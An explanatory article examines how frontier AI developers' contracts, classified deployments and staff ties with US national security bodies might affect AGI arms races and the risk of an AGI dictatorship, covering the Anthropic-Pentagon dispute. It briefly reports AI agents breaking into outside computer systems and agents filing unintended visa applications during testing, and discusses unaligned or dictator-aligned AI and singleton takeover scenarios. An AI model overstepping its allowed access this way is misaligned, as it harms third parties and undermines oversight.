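# How frontier AI developers' ties to national security institutions affect arms races and governance after AGI

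## What is the worry about AI developers' ties to national security institutions?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them now work closely with national security institutions, meaning armed forces, intelligence agencies, and the ministries and offices that direct them. The companies sign defence contracts, share staff with agencies, run models on classified networks and let government experts test new systems. Governments have legal powers over the companies and help them keep out spies. These ties are closest in the United States, where most leading developers have their headquarters.

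Whether AI developers' ties to national security institutions are dangerous depends largely on what one expects from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. There is no agreed test for when AGI has arrived, and writers often use the term for quite different systems. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a sceptical essay from Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagines AGI that would bring "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage" and could overthrow the US government. A system that wrote software and drafted reports as well as a competent professional might meet the definition above without doing either. Much of the worry depends on AGI being closer to what Aschenbrenner imagines.

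### An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

A short statement of the worry appeared in early 2025 in the comments under a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In the post, *Is American democracy at risk*, a member named Sanjay asked whether readers should put some of their money and time into defending checks and balances in the United States. Writing a few weeks into Donald Trump's second presidency, Sanjay listed warning signs such as Trump's dismissal of 17 inspectors general (the officials who audit government), and mentioned AI only to say that deregulation might raise the risk of losing control of it.

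In discussing what effective altruists were good at, one of the commenters wanted the movement at least to be realistic about what the new administration meant for the idea that democracies should beat China in AI. Another replied that AI was the one area where the movement had an advantage, because of its members' connections. This commenter said members could press Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to stop talking about "entente", Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies that stays ahead of autocracies in AI. They could also press for Anthropic to break with Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large military business. Anthropic partnered with Palantir in November 2024 to offer its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell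 AI*.

The answer was cool. Cutting ties with Palantir would hardly move the date of AGI, a commenter wrote, and was probably not the main lever on whether the United States became a soft dictatorship. It would also require Anthropic's leaders to act against their own clear interests. And a Chinese victory in the AI race carried a real risk of very bad outcomes, whereas the United States might recover fairly quickly and would probably stay somewhat less dictatorial than China even at its worst. (The same commenter conceded that the democratic United States has been much keener than China to intervene in other countries' business.)

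The critic of Palantir then argued that if AGI arrives while Trump is in office, the depth of the companies' involvement with national security institutions becomes "a crux for the future of the lightcone", meaning that humanity's whole reachable future depends on it. In the commenter's view, hopes for American recovery rested on institutional inertia, which would not hold once the people in power could try to establish an AGI dictatorship. When another reader asked for an explanation, the commenter gave two reasons. The first was that embedding the companies in these institutions intensifies the AI arms race and so shortens the time to AGI. The second was that it makes the "singleton" after AGI, a single power at the top of the world, more likely to be either unaligned or "technically aligned to being an AGI dictatorship".

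The thread contains no further argument. We shouldn't expect too much of a comment, but this one makes several separate causal claims and uses some unusual terms in very few words.

### What the terms mean

In an *arms race*, rivals each build up a capability because the others do, even though all would prefer to avoid the resulting expense or loss of safety. So two companies that compete hard to sell a better product, and are both glad to be competing, are not in an arms race. States can end up in one through a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other responds in kind, even if neither wants a war.

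An AI is *aligned*, as the word is used here, when it pursues the goals its controllers intend, whether or not those goals are good. Many people instead use the word for an AI that acts well towards humanity in general, so "aligned to a dictatorship" sounds like a contradiction to them. Here it means an AI that does exactly what a dictator wants. Better alignment techniques therefore reduce only one of the commenter's two dangers. They may even increase the other, since a would-be dictator has little use for an AI that disobeys.

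*Singleton* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world in which a single decision-making agency holds power at the highest level and can prevent challenges to its rule. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI system, and the term does not imply that it rules badly. The commenter writes of "the" singleton as if AGI were bound to produce one, which is a big assumption.

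*Lock-in* occurs when a set of rulers, values or institutions becomes extremely hard to change. A singleton would be well placed to cause it, but it could also happen if a few regimes each became entrenched at home, with none ruling the others.

*Institutional inertia* is the tendency of laws, courts, agencies and habits to persist, which can slow or block abrupt political change. A president who wants to stay in office past the legal limit needs the cooperation of judges, election officials, generals and many clerks, most of whom will be inclined to carry on as before. People usually complain about this inertia because it also frustrates reformers.

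### Five claims inside the argument

With the vocabulary in place, the comment comes apart into five claims:

1. Ties to national security institutions speed up the development of AGI.
2. Faster development lowers safety.
3. The ties put control of AGI in the hands of a government, or of a few people in it.
4. Existing institutions fail to restrain those people.
5. The result lasts.

There are two arguments for worrying about AI developers' ties to national security institutions, and a person can accept one without the other. The first is that these ties lead to rushed development, which in turn leads to an AI that nobody controls. The second is that they lead to an AI firmly under the control of a few people.

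Ties to national security institutions could bring AGI forward in two ways. First, the money, computing power, data or political backing that come with them could produce work that private investors would not otherwise have funded. A contract to run an existing model on a classified network pays for use of that model, but does not necessarily fund the next one. Second, officials in a rival state might see a developer move closer to the American military, conclude that they are behind, and spend more, which would lead the Americans to do the same. Even a small contract could have this effect, provided that the rival was watching and was not already going as fast as it could. In either case, the ties would have to speed up development more than vetting, secrecy and procurement rules slowed it down. The reply about Palantir amounted to a denial that this one relationship had any such effect.

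The two arguments are connected because the commenter's is conditional on AGI arriving "under this administration". A few months' acceleration might make little difference to safety research but still determine who is president when AGI arrives.

Faster development may lower safety, but only under certain conditions. Making AI safe would have to take calendar time that extra staff or computing power could not replace. Developers under pressure would have to respond by cutting tests and safeguards. And a slower pace would have to give them months that they actually used for safety. If researchers learn most about alignment by experimenting on the most capable models, some safety work speeds up too, and the effect on safety depends on how far that work falls behind the rest of development.

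An armed force that rents access to a model does not control it. Control means something like possessing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with the hardware run it) or having the power to dictate what the company trains and whom it serves. Aschenbrenner expects the American state to end up with this kind of control. The forum post *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* summarizes his premises, which are that spending, computing power and algorithmic efficiency will each grow about a hundredfold, with some further gains on top, that this growth is enough to reach AGI, and that AGI is essential to military competition. From these, Aschenbrenner infers that the national security state will take over AI research and the major data centres. The post finds every premise believable but disputes that a takeover has to follow. *Dawn of the “national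 security” tier of AI* describes a looser outcome, in which AI above some level of general intelligence goes into a separate tier and its makers enter de facto partnerships with the US government.

People who worry about these ties tend to overlook that a government may not need them to take control of AGI. According to *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, current laws already appear adequate for a government to take control of AGI as a military technology, if it takes the technology's potential seriously, and informal monitoring and steering would be even easier. If so, a government takeover of AGI is more likely, but voluntary ties matter less to it, because a developer that had refused every contract could be placed under the same orders. It also matters who within the government controls AGI. An agency that answers to a legislature and courts is very different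 from a president's inner circle, and the worry applies only if the inner circle controls AGI or could easily gain control of it through the agency.

Existing institutions would fail to restrain such people if AGI could do the work of the officials, soldiers and police who can limit a ruler today by refusing orders, or if it let a ruler act faster than courts and legislatures could respond. They might also fail for reasons unrelated to AI, though participants in the forum thread disagreed about this. Sanjay thought business would be a poor check on the administration because some companies had changed their internal policies so quickly to suit it. This concern applies directly to AI developers that depend on government goodwill. Another participant thought that Trump would neither seek a third term nor openly defy a court, and regarded a president's power to dismiss officials as a form of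 democratic accountability.

AGI could also break democracy in ways that don't depend on these ties. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, explores how human-level AGI could radically concentrate the global economy and break democratic and egalitarian institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning a severe but unlikely outcome. Such concentration could happen without any defence contracts, so not every reason to fear for democracy after AGI is a reason to fear the ties.

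The last issue is durability. Dictatorships end because rulers die, their lieutenants fall out, economies fail, foreign powers intervene, or people stop believing in the regime. For an AGI dictatorship to last, AI would have to prevent most of these. Foreign intervention is the hardest to prevent, which is presumably why the commenter invokes a singleton, a regime with no outside rivals to topple it. The AI would also have to stay obedient while its owners changed and engineers replaced it with newer versions.

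The argument can survive doubt about all five claims, because it needs only that the ties raise the odds. Some invented figures show how. Say that a small group in government gains control of AGI with probability 0.6 if the ties exist and 0.5 if they don't; that institutions then fail to restrain it with probability 0.2; and that the result lasts with probability 0.5. The ties add 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one percentage point, to the chance of a lasting dictatorship. For anyone who thinks that the entire future is at stake, a percentage point is enormous. But if the government would have taken control in any case, the 0.1 shrinks towards zero and takes the whole product with it, however frightening the other numbers look. (The ties could still do harm by weakening the companies as a check, which would raise the 0.2.)

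### The view from the other side

People who favour the ties think that if a developer refused them, AGI would end up in someone else's hands, and probably worse ones. They do not generally think that AGI would be safe in a government's hands.

That someone else may be an authoritarian state. If the Chinese government can draw on the best Chinese models while American developers avoid working closely with their own government, democracies may give up the lead without slowing anyone down. On this view, the ties also protect the technology, because a company on its own would struggle to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its models. Both the sceptical reply on the forum and Amodei's entente rely on the fear of China.

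The danger may also come from the AI company itself. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), made this case when he announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier on security grounds. In the statement, which the forum post *Department of War* reproduces, he accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over the military's operational decisions, and said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. The point has some force, even if one dislikes how he used it. Nobody elected the heads of AI companies, and if AGI is as powerful as the worried side supposes, a company that alone controls it could become a dictator too.

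Hegseth's kind of accountability depends on elections, but the fear of an AGI dictatorship concerns what happens between elections or after they have ended. A president may have a democratic right to command the armed forces when he gains control of AGI, but the forum commenter worried about whether anyone could later take that control away from him.

Both camps tend to assume that whoever gets AGI first may keep the advantage for a very long time. If a lead in AGI brings only a year or two of modest superiority, an American AGI dictatorship and losing to China are both less dangerous, and there is much less reason to hurry. If the advantage does last, the camps disagree about who is more likely to control AGI, how much worse one controller would be than another, and how much developers' ties to national security institutions change those odds. The sceptic on the forum ranked even a badly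 damaged United States above China. That ranking depended on American institutions continuing to work to some extent, but the commenter claimed that AGI would make those same institutions ineffective.

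## What ties exist between frontier AI developers and national security institutions?

An army can buy a chatbot to help its clerks write memos, or it can have a developer's engineers adapt a model for intelligence analysis. Both arrangements tie a developer to a national security institution, but they give the army very different things. American developers now have seven kinds of tie to their government's security institutions:

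| Tie | What the developer gets | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Revenue and a large group of users | Finished software |
| Joint development | Payment for custom work, and knowledge of military problems | Models adapted to its own tasks, and an early view of what is coming |
| Classified deployment | Entry to a market that is slow and costly to join | Models it can use on secret data |
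| Testing of models | Expert checks for dangers such as hacking ability | Advance knowledge of what new models can do |
| Protection from spies | Warnings, and the prosecution of thieves | Less leakage of technology to rivals |
| Movement of staff | Contacts, and knowledge of how the military buys | Former colleagues inside the companies |
| Government direction | Sometimes clearer rules or official favour | The power to set terms or to exclude a company |

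One contract can create several of these ties. A developer can end most of them, though it may lose money or goodwill. The exception is government direction, which officials can impose on an unwilling company.

### From bans to contracts

OpenAI's usage policy barred military work until January 2024, and Meta at first barred it for its Llama models too. Anthropic had set out to make its Claude model "harmless". Fortune (2024) reported that by November 2024 all three companies had declared military work acceptable and were seeking it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once said there were things he would never do with the Department of Defense, but the company's policy no longer contained any such commitment. One venture capitalist told Fortune that the reluctance had begun to weaken about two years earlier, and credited an essay on "American Dynamism" from the investment firm Andreessen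 Horowitz.

Anthropic partnered with Palantir that same November, which gave Claude a deeper role in the military than any rival's model had. Palantir was already approved for classified work, so Claude could reach classified systems through Palantir's products.

Direct contracts followed on 14 July 2025, when the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs AI adoption at the Pentagon, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon may have paid far less. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. The Pentagon did not specify the missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to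 'Support US Warfighters'* lists some of the systems on which the models would run, including the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining battlefield data.

Albon's account also contains an early sign of how political these awards could be. Earlier that summer, Donald Trump had threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts after the two fell out publicly. Musk's company, xAI, still received an award, even though a recent update to its Grok model had led it to make a series of racist and antisemitic comments.

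### What the contract documents contain

The public learned little about the terms of the July 2025 Pentagon contracts until September 2026, when The Intercept, an American news site, published documents it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped with the lawsuit and has a web page for the documents. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, covering the contracts and later amendments.

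The stated purpose was to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which seems to cover almost everything an army does. Biddle lists intended uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting", and reports that the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

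All four agreements also contain an "information sharing" provision, under which the company and the department exchange data. This is a good reason to class the contracts as joint development, because the Pentagon arranged to learn what the companies expected to build next, which buyers of ordinary software do not learn. According to contract passages reproduced by the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, the developers had to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about forthcoming models so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise".

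Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it forecasts the risks of its own products, and she prefers independent assessments. That conflict may be a reason for the Pentagon to trust the forecasts less, but even a biased forecast could give defence officials information about coming capabilities that legislators and the public lack.

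The documents on OpenAI go a little further than the rest, covering the "testing, evaluation, and refinement" of "OpenAI Mission Models", versions designed for national security work. One document defines these as having "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this wording comes from a rejected draft, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told Biddle that the contracts have engineers working in lockstep with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She may be right, but the documents don't confirm this for the Mission Models, because they don't specify which "national security problem sets" the models are for.

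Developers have also offered to help build weapons-related systems. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (February 2026) reported that xAI was bidding in a Pentagon contest to write software for autonomous drones. OpenAI had a smaller part in a bid. It would turn spoken commands into digital instructions, but would not work on drone control, weapon integration or target selection.

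### Onto the classified networks

Before 2026, Claude was the only AI tool that the Pentagon permitted in classified settings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the technology, that Claude was in use in the American war against Iran by March 2026. The Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which lets the military use a model for anything legal, without further limits set by the company. Anthropic refused to give up two of its limits, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026.

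On 1 May the War Department announced agreements to use AI on classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The stated purpose is "lawful operational use" (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*, press release). The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, where the level indicates how sensitive the data on a Pentagon cloud system may be. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026).

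The eight agreements differed more than the announcement suggested. OpenAI said its part referred to a deal it had struck earlier in the year. A Pentagon official told reporters that some companies had active contracts while others had only agreed to terms, with formal contracts to come, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*. A source told the newspaper that Nvidia's deal covered its Nemotron models, not its chips, and contained language about civil liberties and constitutional rights. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that guardrails were negotiable and that the companies held different views on them.

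Not all eight were "frontier" companies in the usual sense. Oracle mainly provides the computing power that other firms' models run on. In a letter to Pete Hegseth that July, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that Reflection, a start-up, had not yet released an AI model to the public. One of Reflection's backers is 1789 Capital, an investment firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

Newer suppliers say the military now takes less than three months to bring them onto classified networks for secret and top-secret data, down from 18 months or longer, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which carries reporting by Reuters. The new figure comes only from the companies, and those that want military business have reason to sound ready. The figure also doesn't show how the Pentagon saved the time. It could have added staff and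 organized paperwork better, or it could have made its checks less thorough, which would be more troubling for anyone worried about haste.

The faster process helped the Pentagon replace Anthropic. Michael told reporters that by 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish within the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him calling the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, whoever had made it. He also claimed that military users of Maven liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Anthropic's. In the spring, however, Pentagon staff and contractors had told Reuters that they thought Anthropic's tools were superior and were reluctant to lose them. Michael was defending his own decision, so his account of users' preferences should be treated with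 some caution. Still, if his 90% figure is roughly right, a developer deeply embedded in classified systems proved replaceable in well under a year.

### GenAI.mil

Most of the Pentagon's AI users never use a classified model. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The military version of ChatGPT supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, including tasks such as filling out travel forms.

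The number of people using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has grown quickly, although the published figures do not all measure the same thing. The platform had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million "daily users" in mid-June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). The word "daily" is doubtful, because six weeks earlier the department had counted 1.3 million people who had ever used the platform, and nearly all of them would have had to come back every day. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives a figure of almost 1.7 million for the start of July. In September, the Pentagon's top AI officer said more than 2 million people had used the platform in a single week, which would be roughly two thirds of everyone the department wanted to reach (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than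 2 million users in one week*).

Some of this use is compulsory, or nearly so. One official told Vincent that staff had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Another, who pays for Claude at home, claimed to do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's claim in May that personnel had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Perhaps the tools differ between offices, or the department counts very simple things as agents. In either case, the number of users is weak evidence of how much the military depends on AI.

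GenAI.mil gets many Pentagon staff used to its suppliers' products and gives those suppliers a customer they would hate to lose, but it gives the government no say over what a developer trains next. A company excluded from the Pentagon can still do business with the rest of government. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic, which had been excluded, announced a sales agreement that covers federal, state and local bodies, with a 40% discount on usage, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

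### Testing, protection and staff

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is the main civilian body for testing models. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to examine major models before and after release. These agreements give the developers a check by outside experts and let the government see dangerous capabilities before the public does.

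An executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity adds a channel for testing models besides CAISI, which is not a national security institution. The order provides for voluntary tests run by the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency responsible for electronic spying and for protecting sensitive government networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports federal testing and has named CAISI as a possible home for it. The choice of tester matters because the NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its work, so it might want to use an unreleased model that it finds to be very good at hacking, while a civilian agency would see the model only as a hazard.

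Protection from spies is harder to document, since neither side has much reason to publicize it. In one public example, the Justice Department set up a task force by a memorandum of 13 October 2026 and announced it on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its purpose as coordinating the department's AI cases and countering misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they file charges or settle, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Prosecution may deter thieves, but it does little to stop a foreign agency from copying a model's weights. The task force also puts officials who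 protect the developers in the same body as officials who could bring cases against them.

People also move between AI developers and national security institutions. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that Cyber Command had a $3.5 million contract with OpenAI and describes it as the company's largest publicly recorded payout from the federal government. As a former commander, Nakasone would know how such an organization makes decisions and purchases, though his seat on the board does not prove favouritism.

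Caroline Zier, previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, now leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security. At a conference on 2 November 2026, she urged American negotiators to be careful about what they share with China in any AI talks. People like Zier may bring the Pentagon's habits to a developer, including its view of China. They may also help a company understand what it is agreeing to and write better limits into its contracts. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI's published principles from July 2026 bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

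### The White House and the Super Intelligence Force

In the summer of 2026 the White House began to deal with developers more directly, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticized the approach as "ad-hoc", while the companies proposed ideas that would keep them receiving federal contracts. Confidential work on safety can be sensible, since a public list of weaknesses would help attackers. But it also lets a company discuss its safety duties and its sales with the same government at the same time, in private.

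On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a public agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", so no court will enforce it, but a president could use the power to award or withdraw contracts to make companies comply.

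On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, chairs it. The Hindustan Times, citing media reports of the charter, names three vice chairs: Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

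The force's reported charter covers much more than defence. The force is to examine AI risks to banking, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply. It will also consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. It has 120 days to give Trump a report covering these risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

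So far the force can only make recommendations. But in an interview on 17 October, reported by MeriTalk (2026), Clayton described something close to a command. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, and Clayton said that the government "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organizations, fix their systems and prevent a repeat. Most people would want someone in government to do that, but it is more unusual for the head of the intelligence agencies to do it.

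The force's membership matters for the fear of an AGI dictatorship, which depended on whether an accountable agency or a president's inner circle would have control. The force draws its members from agencies with their own legal duties, but it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority. Michael's position is also awkward, because he buys AI for the military, leads its side of the dispute with Anthropic and now helps write recommendations for how the government should oversee the whole industry.

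### How China and Europe compare

China ties civilian institutions to its military through a formal policy called *military-civil fusion*, while the United States has built such ties piecemeal. Under the Chinese policy, the state directs civilian companies, universities and laboratories to contribute to military strength, and encourages the transfer of defence technology to the civilian economy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and has chaired the commission in charge of it since 2017. A 2017 national intelligence law also requires organizations to support intelligence work.

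China's policy of military-civil fusion does not mean that every Chinese AI company works for the army, and official plans are a poor guide to how well the military and civilian sectors cooperate. The American and Chinese systems differ more clearly in what happens when a company objects. Anthropic publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms, sued, won in one federal court and then lost in another, and kept selling to civilian agencies. A Chinese developer could hardly do the same. If the American government punished refusal more heavily, or if courts stopped hearing such cases, the two systems would look more alike even without an American policy of fusion.

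China's armed forces can also benefit from American developers that have no relationship with them. C4ISRNet published a report in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. A developer that refused every defence contract at home could still have its models used by a foreign military.

European governments have to decide how far to rely on foreign suppliers. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use models from Mistral AI, the leading French developer. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI lists cyber-defence partnerships with Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. A government that buys from a foreign developer gets help with its defences but has much less power to direct the company, and may have to worry about what the company's own government could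 order it to do.

### What secrecy hides

The Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying any of the eight companies it named in May. In her letter of 6 July, Warren (2026) complained that the department had told Congress nothing about the breadth or substance of the contracts except that they allowed all lawful operational use on classified systems. She asked for the full texts, whether the terms were identical, and whether any company had received an offer that the department had not made to Anthropic. She also asked whether anyone had discussed the Reflection award with Donald Trump Jr. Warren opposes the administration, but The Intercept's documents support her complaint about secrecy. In OpenAI's February agreement for classified networks, all the text under a heading on the refinement of Mission Models is redacted. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the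 other contractors when it published.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), argues that the rules for military AI increasingly come from contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies rather than from laws or regulations. Where she is right, keeping a contract secret also keeps the public from seeing the rules. Even the unclassified record has gaps. Poulson found that readers must log in to a government account to see the disclosure of OpenAI's Cyber Command contract.

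Once a model is running on a classified network, its developer may see little more of how it is used than the public does, and may have no way to learn whether anyone has broken the limits in its contract. In late April 2026, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, arguing that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge.

The Pentagon's own AI overseers are short-staffed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the unit in charge of responsible AI use had filled three of its 10 authorized posts as of February 2026, according to UA.News' *GAO*, a summary of a Defense News report. Of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 remained incomplete in April. The department accepted the auditors' recommendation to address the shortage, but officials said they did not expect to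 fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganized.

The 1 May announcement does not specify who holds a model's weights when it runs on a classified network, or whether the department could keep using the model if its maker withdrew. These technical details may be the most important missing information about who would control AGI. If the department could keep using the model, it would already have part of what it needs to control it. Congress may yet get to read the contracts. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the companies' dealings with the administration.

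## What happens when a developer refuses the military's terms?

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal business. The lawsuits that followed put emails, memos and sworn statements on the public record, so the dispute is the best available test of who holds power when a developer and a military disagree. Much of the detail comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts before ruling mostly for Anthropic.

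### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic set looser rules for these users than for the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision. The Pentagon worked under these limits for about two years, during which its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work.

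In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so any deal that kept Anthropic's bans would have been an exception to his written policy.

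Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, traded emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he objected that lawmakers had written the existing rules before AI changed what a government could learn about its citizens. He thought this left a gap in the law, so a promise to obey it would not have met his objection. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

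### The deadline and the designation

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

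These threats fit together badly, since one presents Claude as a danger to the military and the other as something the military can't do without. (A defender of Hegseth could answer that depending on a supplier who might say no is itself the danger.)

Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

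The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March, Michael wrote the memo describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. On 3 March, Hegseth signed formal determinations under two different statutes. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days.

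### Should a supplier hold a veto?

Someone could share both of Anthropic's worries and still think the Pentagon was right. Elected legislators decide what the armed forces may do, and courts can enforce those decisions, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners. If every supplier added its own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to remember during a war whose rules applied to which tool. According to Michael's sworn statement, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Commanders would understandably not want an operation to wait on that call.

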